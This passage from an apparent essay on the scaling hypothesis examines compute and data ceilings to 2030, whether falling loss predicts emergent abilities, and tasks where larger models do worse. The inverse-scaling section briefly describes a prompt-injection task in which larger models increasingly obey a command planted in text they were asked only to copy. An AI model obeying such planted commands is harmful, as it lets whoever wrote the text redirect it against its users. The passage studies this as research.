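But an advocate can give the same reply after any failure. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can't write a publishable scientific paper, the advocate can ask for 10^27, then 10^28. As with Popper's white ravens, no failure counts against the claim until the advocate names a maximum scale.

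### What each further step costs

On Branwen's curve, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 10 per cent, and halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute (2^(1/0.048)). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, halving the loss would take about nine years.

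Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people misread the curves because of how researchers draw them. In Kaplan and colleagues' chart, the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis only about half of one, so a very weak response to compute looks like steady progress. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. With an exponent of 0.05, compute must then grow as the twentieth power of accuracy, whereas problems that computer scientists call tractable rarely need compute that grows faster than the third power. He calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Better algorithms have divided the compute needed for a given result by about three each year, but in his view they haven't changed the twentieth power.

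Accuracy can be measured in other ways, and Ord's measure may understate the value of a lower loss. Loss fell by only about a quarter between GPT-2 and GPT-3, yet the change in abilities surprised most researchers. Ord accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster than accuracy. He also explains that the laboratories went ahead because training runs in 2020 were so small that a large company could afford one thousands of times bigger, and the possible benefits were worth far more than the cost.

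That room for growth is limited. Starting from GPT-3's loss of 1.73, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. If the curve has a floor, the defence of "not enough scale yet" may be false. With the floor of 1.19 used earlier as an illustration, no amount of compute would halve GPT-3's loss.

### The largest run that anyone could build

The defence becomes a claim with a date attached if the advocate accepts a ceiling on compute. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

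| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Production of AI chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (the minimum time that each training step takes) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electric power would be the first constraint. Halving GPT-3's loss on Branwen's curve would take about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, three times as much. Better algorithms could make up the difference, but an advocate who counts on them should say so and state the scale in effective compute.

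*AI in 2030*, a later Epoch report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trend to a similar figure, about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on computers costing about 200 billion dollars. It treats investment as the largest uncertainty. The November 2026 dashboard sets no new ceiling, but its data-centre figures allow a rough check. The 2024 estimate assumed that the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips could support a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. In proportion, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million. The largest known data centre has 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, so a run at the ceiling would need about six data centres of that size.

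The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The ceiling is 400 times higher, which would take about 3.7 years to reach if compute grew fivefold each year. If Grok 4 and a run at the ceiling both used all their compute for pretraining, Branwen's curve implies a loss about 25 per cent lower at the ceiling, roughly the same reduction as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. With the illustrative floor, the reduction would be only about 8 per cent. An advocate who says that a missing ability needs "more scale" in the next few years is therefore relying on a reduction of roughly 8 to 25 per cent, plus any gains from better methods.

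Chip supply will probably slow the growth of training runs. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of all installed AI computing capacity, and that this capacity grew 2.3-fold a year. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, in just under five years a single run would need every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) points out that the top laboratories have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share is large, they can keep up the pace only if the whole industry builds faster, and it already spends nearly a trillion dollars a year.

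*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a lower ceiling, calculating that a $140 billion training system in 2028 could train models with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The next step on the trend, a $770 billion system in 2030, probably won't happen unless AI has become much more capable by then. When budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, which the post puts at 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. A tenfold increase would then take nearly seven years instead of less than two. The November dashboard reports that chip prices have improved faster, by 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but a tenfold increase would still take almost six years at that rate. An advocate who asks for "just ten times more" after 2028 may therefore be asking critics to wait until the mid-2030s.

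### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, since updated), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate when developers will have used all the public text that people have written. They start with about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web in 2024, though the figure could be between 130 trillion and 2,100 trillion. They judge 10 to 40 per cent of this good enough to train on. They treat training on the same text several times as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. This gives the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

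The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which agrees with the paper's median date of 2028. The paper's range is 2026 to 2032.

This stock also implies a limit on compute. At six operations per parameter per token and Hoffmann and colleagues' 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3 × D², FLOP. For 400 trillion tokens, that is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. A run at Epoch's ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the estimated stock.

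The limit on text is less strict than the limit on power because developers can use other data. *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, if training on them improves useful abilities as much as training on text does. It also cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of generated training data. An advocate may count on such sources, but claiming that more generated reasoning will help is different from claiming that more web text will, and the loss laws have a long record only for text.

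### If the internet were larger

Patel's sceptic argues that the shortage of text defeats scaling. On his rough reading of the curves, an AI that can write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP, which requires about 100,000 times more data than we seem to have. The size of the gap depends on how one counts the data. By the formula above, 10^35 FLOP requires about 6 × 10^17 tokens, about 1,400 times the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimate. All the images and video on the web, which they put at about 1,650 trillion tokens, would fill only a small part of that gap.

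The believer replies that the data shortage is beside the point, because scaling up a simple model would have produced a human-level mind "if the internet was a lot bigger". He finds it remarkable that intelligence is so easy to make, and he thinks synthetic data will probably work too.

The believer's claim is about a world with a larger internet, so no actual training run can refute it directly. It also assumes the pretraining thesis, which the sceptic disputes. Today's curves would look the same even if a model with a very low loss still lacked something essential. Patel gave the sceptic a 30 per cent chance of being right.

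Researchers can still test the part about data by limiting the raw text available for training. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes two models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 40 billion tokens, with only 10 billion tokens of raw text available. One model trained on the raw text four times, and its test scores levelled off or rose slowly as it ran out of new text. The other trained on the raw text once, with generated passages of reasoning added, and kept improving, most clearly in mathematics.

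The experiment supports the view that a shortage of fresh text can cause a plateau and that generated text can postpone it. However, 10 billion tokens is only 1/40,000 of the estimated stock, and generated passages may help less when the model has already read almost everything. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also warns that models trained repeatedly on synthetic text can lose the rarer parts of the original text, so its method keeps the generated text close to real sources.

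### Five conditions that can excuse a failed run

Lack of data is only one possible excuse for a failed run. Besides his ten ways a run can go wrong, Beren Millidge gives five conditions that successful scaling has to meet. An advocate can blame the failure on any condition that wasn't met, but each explanation implies something that other researchers could check.

| Condition | How it can excuse a failed run | A check that does not rely on the failed result |
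|---|---|---|
| Objective: a lower loss must mean a better model of the data. | The model learned to predict text, which was the wrong goal for the task. | Train small models on the old and the new objective with equal compute, and compare how fast each improves with size. |
| Data: the text must be plentiful, complex and learnable. | The text was too scarce, too noisy or too unlike the task. | Remove part of the text from smaller runs and see whether they fall short in the same way. |
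| Architecture: the network must be able to represent the patterns in the data and stay numerically stable as it grows. | The design could not carry useful signals through so many layers. | Measure the signals in each layer, and train a different design at the same size. |
| Optimiser and training procedure: training must stay stable and keep reducing loss. | The learning rate or another setting was wrong at this scale. | Fix the same tuning effort for every model size before the large run. |
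| Infrastructure: hardware and software must work correctly at full scale. | A fault spoiled the run. | Find the fault, repair it and publish the expected loss before running again. |

The checks have to produce evidence independent of the poor result. For example, a software fault may let a model see part of the text it is supposed to predict. Millidge notes that such a leak can do no visible harm in a small model and then cause a baffling collapse in a large one. An engineer can test for the leak by changing a later word in a passage. If the model's predictions for earlier words change, the leak exists, whatever the final loss was. If they don't, the advocate needs another explanation for the disappointing result.

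A check can also show that a poor result blamed on scale came partly from the training settings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on only 100 million tokens, repeated many times. With a common setting for *weight decay*, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising, the loss was 3.88. A developer might have blamed the lack of text. With much stronger weight decay, and the other settings tuned to match, the same text gave a loss of 3.42. This 12 per cent reduction is larger than ten times the compute would bring on Branwen's curve.

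The shortage of text was real too. Across models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, having less text hurt larger models more. So if missing data caused a poor result, the shortfall should be larger in bigger models and shrink when the developer adds text. If it stays the same, the data was not the cause.

Advocates should also run these checks on successful models. Checking only the failures would be one-sided, like the tuning by Hestness and colleagues, who searched harder for better settings when a model did worse than their line predicted.

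### A rule for judging the defence

"Not enough scale yet" is a fair defence when the advocate names the scale at which the method should succeed, the failed run met the other conditions, and results below the named scale already improve with size. The scale should also be within reach. The sceptic's figure of 10^35 FLOP is precise, but it is 500,000 times Epoch's ceiling for 2030, so nobody could test it this decade.

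Brown and colleagues largely met this standard before they trained GPT-3. They had a definite size in mind, a smooth trend in loss and a record of gains at each smaller size. Their evidence was weakest for the ability they cared about most, learning from examples in the prompt, because they had only a plausible argument that it would follow the same trend.

Branwen forecast a loss of 1.24 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used more compute than that in total, although some of it may have gone into reinforcement learning. If a laboratory pretrained a model at that scale on suitable text and got a loss of 1.5, it could not blame the higher loss on a lack of compute.

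The trend also has to be steep enough to reach the predicted score. Suppose a model scores 22 per cent on a test and each tenfold increase in compute has added 2 points. The factor of 400 between Grok 4 and Epoch's ceiling is 2.6 tenfold steps, so the trend would reach about 27 per cent by 2030. An advocate who promises 80 per cent by then is predicting a sharp change in the trend and needs to explain why it would happen. On some tasks scores fall as models grow, and there the advocate has to say at what scale the decline will reverse.

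This rule would have rejected some defences that turned out to be right. The 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the full-size model got 80 per cent. Someone who had seen only the versions up to 6 billion parameters would have had almost no trend to point to. The rule applies to the evidence an advocate has at the time. An advocate without a trend can still train the larger model, but should call the run an experiment until the result is in.

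## Whether falling loss predicts which abilities appear

The smaller versions of GPT-3 that failed at three-digit addition lay on the same smooth loss curve as the full-size model that succeeded. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicted the large model's loss, but it had no term for addition. To get from the loss version of the hypothesis to the capability or emergence version, an advocate also needs a relation between loss and performance on a particular task.

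Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls the loss law a "ratio law" because it gives the change in loss for a given change in compute but doesn't guarantee any level of capability at any budget. Lu focuses mainly on the time, electricity and hardware that a laboratory needs to deliver the compute, which the law also leaves out.

### Abilities missing from small models

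In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of cases in which models scored no better than chance across a wide range of training compute and then rose well above it. The same ability can appear at quite different scales in different model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models began to score above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23, five times as much.

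GPT-3's failure on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, was a poor guide to what larger models could do. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then scored well above chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and eight times the compute. On Branwen's curve, eight times the compute lowers loss by only about 10 per cent, and nobody could have predicted from that figure that PaLM would do better than guessing.

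The 2022 team also saw that all-or-nothing scoring might be hiding steady improvement. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But the team could not use this improvement to predict the scale at which scores would rise, and some of the jumps came on classification tasks, which have no long answers that a model could get partly right.

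### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose a task needs a ten-token answer, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting a token wrong. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10, where p is the per-token accuracy.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost 0% |
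| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

Per-token accuracy rises 40 points in the first step, while the exact-match score barely moves. In the last step, a 5-point rise in per-token accuracy adds 25 points to the exact-match score. A plot of exact-match scores alone would show two models that can't do the task, followed by three that do it increasingly well.

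A short test makes the jump look even sharper. The second model has about a 55 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, but it would get about 60 right on a test of 10,000.

But someone who measured the error rate per token could have forecast the jump in the exact-match score. The rates for the first three models are 80, 40 and 20 per cent. If the rate keeps halving, the next two models will have rates of 10 and 5 per cent, and will get 35 and 60 per cent of whole answers right.

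The example assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, the two columns would be identical and there would be no jump. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

### The arithmetic experiment and the vision models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed this explanation and tested it on four OpenAI models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, after two worked examples. They scored the same outputs in two ways.

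When they counted only exact answers, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped. When they used *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or change to reach the right answer, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact answers. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the p^10 calculation implies.

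They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had claimed there appeared under exact match or multiple choice, two all-or-nothing scoring rules. This would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules anyway, so a direct comparison is better evidence. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

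The vision experiments tested whether a scoring rule alone could produce a jump. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in image models. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff, larger networks suddenly seemed able to reconstruct images. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only if every character in a sequence was right.

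These results show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that every published jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Edit distance is also a generous way to score arithmetic. If the right answer is 4,237 and the model writes 9,237, it gets credit for three correct digits, even though the answer is useless to anyone who needs the sum.

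### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Later researchers looked for jumps that remain when the scoring metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. This would make loss useful for forecasting, but only once it has fallen below that threshold. If all of a laboratory's models are still above it, their scores stay flat and the laboratory can't tell how much further the loss must fall.

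Whether a model learns a skill may also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition from different random starting points. It measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously, unlike exact match. The results still fell into separate clusters. If larger models behave the same way, a forecaster could at best give the probability that a particular run will acquire the ability.

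Some abilities require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim, and it does show that a jump can be more than a product of scoring. But anyone who knows the minimum can predict which models will fail, so the ability is sharp but predictable, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong hypothesis requires it to be unpredictable too.

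Evidence of sudden reorganisation inside a model is harder to interpret. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. A single badly chosen score therefore can't explain the change, but the models were small and the measures describe their text in general, not a useful skill. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when researchers change the score, test questions and prompt, and if they can find the mechanism inside the network.

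### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of a practical ability is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's programming results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions.

It did not extrapolate the ordinary score. It measured each model's *pass rate* on each problem, which is the share of many attempts that succeed, and fitted a power law:

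−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. Like the per-token column in the example above, the formula uses information even from a problem that a small model solves once in a thousand attempts. Suppose the left side is 4 at a hundred-thousandth of the final compute and 2 at a thousandth, so that it halves with each hundredfold increase. At the final compute it would be about 0.7, and the typical pass rate would have risen from 2 per cent to 14 per cent and then to 49 per cent.

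OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It reports that its forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it plots. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. As with its loss forecast, OpenAI gives no figure for the error.

The method covers only problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. This excludes problems the small models can't solve at all, which are the ones where an emergent ability would appear. The forecast therefore tests the capability version of the scaling hypothesis, across a factor of a thousand in compute, but not the emergence version.

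OpenAI also reported that extrapolation failed on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. OpenAI's smaller models had done worse on the test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

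### Why a smooth loss can give an erratic exam score

Multiple-choice exam scores are often no easier to forecast than programming scores, even though the model only has to pick a letter or a phrase. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason, which is that the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

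Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so it picks the right one. (The probabilities are low because the model could also continue with many other words.) A larger model gives the right option 0.06, which lowers the loss on that option from 3.9 to 2.8 nats, as a scaling law would predict. But it gives one wrong option 0.08, so it answers wrongly and the score on the question falls from one to zero.

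The team measured how common this is in five model families and twelve exams. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When the team rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

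The ups and downs don't have to cancel over a long exam, because a shift of probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The Brier score didn't help much either. The remedy Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 can therefore make a curve smooth without making it easy to forecast. The 2024 team found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together, so researchers might be able to fit a trend for each option, but nobody had shown that such trends extrapolate.

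### Forecasting methods from 2026

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the link between loss and scores. The usual method predicts a model's score on each task from its average loss, using a fitted S-shaped curve called a logistic. Hu's team gave this method the true later loss, so any remaining error came from the step between loss and score. Its average error over 66 tasks was 3.56 percentage points. The team's own method, a neural network trained on records of other models' training runs, had an error of 1.99 points, 44 per cent lower.

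| Test | Error from always guessing the average score | Error of the logistic method, given the true loss | Error of Hu and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 points | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |

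On MMLU and BoolQ, predictions based on the exact future loss were hardly better than guessing the average. Most of the network's advantage came from the model's earlier scores on the task. Once the network had those scores, the average loss added nothing, though the losses on individual tokens helped a little. The network's 80 per cent prediction intervals contained 77.6 per cent of the outcomes, so they were only slightly too narrow.

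The network needs data from the first 20 per cent of a training run to forecast the rest, so its forecasts extend by a factor of five in compute, compared with a thousand for OpenAI's coding forecast. It worked on models about ten times larger than those it had learned from, and on one with a different architecture, but the largest had 12 billion parameters and all the tasks were classification. It is a good tool for deciding whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast a much larger model before its training starts.

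In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked which of several models will do best on a hard reasoning test. They ranked 18 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, by their scores on six tests and by their loss on ordinary web text. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.36.

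They instead showed each model a worked solution and recorded how well it predicted each step, for example how often the solution's next token was among the model's top guesses. They chose a combination of such measures using four of the tests, and on the other two it gave a correlation of 0.81. When they used similar measures to forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, the error was about half that of other methods.

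The 0.36 is weaker evidence against loss than it appears, because the 18 models came from different families and had different further training after pretraining, which can improve reasoning without lowering loss on web text. Within a single family, loss can be a much better guide. *Predict before you train* found that among 141 versions of its particle-physics models, those with a lower pretraining loss were consistently better at separating signals from background after some extra training. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) confirmed that loss fell steadily with scale in chemistry, also a narrow field, but found tasks on which loss failed to predict the results.

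An advocate could also predict scores directly from compute, without using loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models to estimate the score that the best 2 per cent of finished models reach at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is 54 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH test and 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

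The team fitted these curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. A 2-point miss is large here, because it can mean that twice as many models scored above the curve as intended. The curves missed by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute, presumably because training methods had improved.

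Zhang and colleagues checked only compute levels that the earlier models already covered, so their result is evidence that the curves are stable over time, but not that they extend to larger models. Still, such a curve lets the capability version predict a specific number at a given compute budget, and a model that fell far short of that number after good further training would count against the claim.

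### Whether a predicted score is a predicted ability

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The pass-or-fail score is closer to the ability for someone who needs a correct sum, because a model whose score rises from 0.6 to 35 per cent has become useful in a way that its per-token accuracy doesn't show. The finer score is more useful for forecasting the change. The two scores don't conflict, and together they offer a way to test the emergence version.

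An advocate of the scaling hypothesis could choose a task that small models fail, measure how well those models predict the steps of a correct answer, and publish a prediction of how much compute a larger model would need to answer half the questions correctly. The worked solutions that Patel and colleagues used suit this test, because a model can give high probability to the right steps before it can produce them unaided.

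Such a forecast would still cover only one test. HumanEval is a favourable case, because a working function is useful in itself. A multiple-choice score is less directly useful, and a forecaster can predict it correctly without knowing whether the model would do as well writing its own answers. To claim that they have predicted an ability, forecasters would have to predict scores on several tests that should all require it but differ in format and content. *Predict before you train* makes only the narrower claim, stating that its results are "not evidence that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions".

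## Tasks on which more scale did not help

A useful task on which larger models do no better, or do worse, would count against the capability version of the scaling hypothesis. Critics have found quite a few such tasks, and several looked decisive for a year or two, until a larger model or a new training method improved the results.

### What a counterexample needs

A task is a convincing counterexample if scores stay flat or fall as compute grows by several orders of magnitude, nothing else changes, and there is a reason to expect they won't start rising at a larger scale.

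The range of model sizes tested matters because some abilities appear only in larger models. A critic who had tested GPT-3 only up to 13 billion parameters would have concluded that scale did not help with three-digit addition.

Keeping other factors fixed is difficult, since a larger model is usually trained on different text, trained differently after pretraining, and made to answer in a different way. The problem is worse for *test-time scaling*, which means spending more compute on each answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes several ways to do this. A model can write one longer chain of reasoning, produce many answers and take a vote, or search among partial solutions. These methods fail in different ways, so a report that accuracy fell "with more compute" means little unless it states which method the researchers used.

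A critic who expects performance on a task to keep falling with scale has to identify a mechanism that scale strengthens, not just extrapolate the curve. If a task penalises a model for predicting its training text well, and larger models predict that text better, performance should keep falling for as long as the training method stays the same.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse scaling* means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, plus a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Some of these models were private, to keep entrants from fitting a task to the quirks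 of one model family.

The organizers also had paid workers check a sample of questions from each task, and the workers agreed with the entrants' labels on 98 to 100 per cent of them. This check matters because a task whose answer key had "true" and "false" swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers gave no second or grand prize because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure it demonstrated would have serious consequences in practice. The winning tasks were therefore good evidence about how models behave, but weaker evidence about *useful* tasks, which the capability version is about.

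McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. A *strong prior* leads a model to repeat memorised text instead of following its instructions. When asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder". In *unwanted imitation*, a model copies human mistakes from its training text. A *distractor* is an easier task that resembles the real one. When asked what a beagle is *not*, a small model might guess, while a larger one confidently answers "dog" because it has learned what beagles are but misses the negation. *Spurious examples* are correct examples in the prompt that suggest the wrong rule.

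On a task about a valid form of argument (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P), small models scored near 100 per cent and large ones near zero. But the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that habitually said "Yes" would get full marks without using any logic. The drop in scores may therefore reflect the loss of that bias in larger models as well as the growth of a human fallacy.

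### What happened at five times the compute

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest.

| Task | What the model must do | Proposed cause | Result on PaLM as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Strong prior | Fell, then rose |
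| Memo Trap | End a well-known phrase with a different word | Strong prior | Fell, then rose slightly |
| Redefine | Use a symbol in a new sense, such as π for 462 | Strong prior | Fell |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying the command in it | Strong prior | Got worse |
| Modus Tollens | Judge a valid "if … then" argument | Unwanted imitation | Fell, then rose |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor | Fell |
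| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Distractor | Fell, then rose slightly |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor | Fell, then rose |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Distractor | Fell |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Spurious examples | Fell, then rose |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Spurious examples | Rose |

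Performance had become U-shaped on six tasks and rose throughout on one, while four still showed inverse scaling. The reversal was often small. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium ones can do only the distractor task, and large ones learn to ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Unless it includes the scale at which performance on a particular task should start to improve, people can use it to explain away any decline, just as they can with "not enough scale yet".

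The prompt mattered as much as model size. Adding one worked example made the scaling curves for all four remaining tasks U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed its reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered the Modus Tollens questions almost perfectly. Much of the decline therefore came from how models interpreted a question asked without an example. Users who gave no example would still have gotten worse answers from a larger model.

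GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra and Into the Unknown, the last of which was one of the four tasks on which larger PaLM models had kept doing worse. On Memo Trap it scored below every GPT-3 model. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute or data, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Memo Trap is one of the better candidates for a lasting counterexample, because models lower their loss partly by memorising text.

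The cause is clearer for Prompt Injection. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy the pattern, and then worsened as they became better at obeying the planted command. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist because the models' training did not separate instructions from other text. They also thought that a change of method, marking the separate parts during training, could reduce the problem.

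Newer work still finds inverse scaling, but in a minority of cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 115 benchmark problems, 7.7 per cent of the total. On these, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 per cent, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54. The gap is partly a result of selecting only problems on which larger models did worse. The paper attributes the gap to prompting, which fits what Wei and colleagues found.

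### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about inference compute in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looking for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. The simplest task begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant probability puzzles, and then asks how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two.

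They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they asked the model to use a particular amount of reasoning. In the *natural* setup, they let it answer each question five times, ranked the answers by reasoning length, and compared accuracy from the shortest to the longest.

Controlling how long a model reasons is a better experiment than comparing answers that naturally differ in length, since a model may naturally write a long answer because it is having difficulty. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an earlier hypothesis that short answers come from models that start on the right path and long ones from models struggling to recover from a bad start. Results on logic puzzles in Gema and colleagues' study support this reading. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and o4-mini all did better when asked to reason for longer, but their naturally longer answers were worse.

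This objection does not undermine the result on the fruit question. Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100 per cent with little or no reasoning and 85 to 90 per cent with long reasoning, in both setups. Its written reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant puzzles. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 barely changed. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Opus 4 fell to about 80 per cent while o3 improved with more reasoning in the controlled setup.

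In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without example students in the prompt, Opus 4 at first relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Adding examples largely corrected this.

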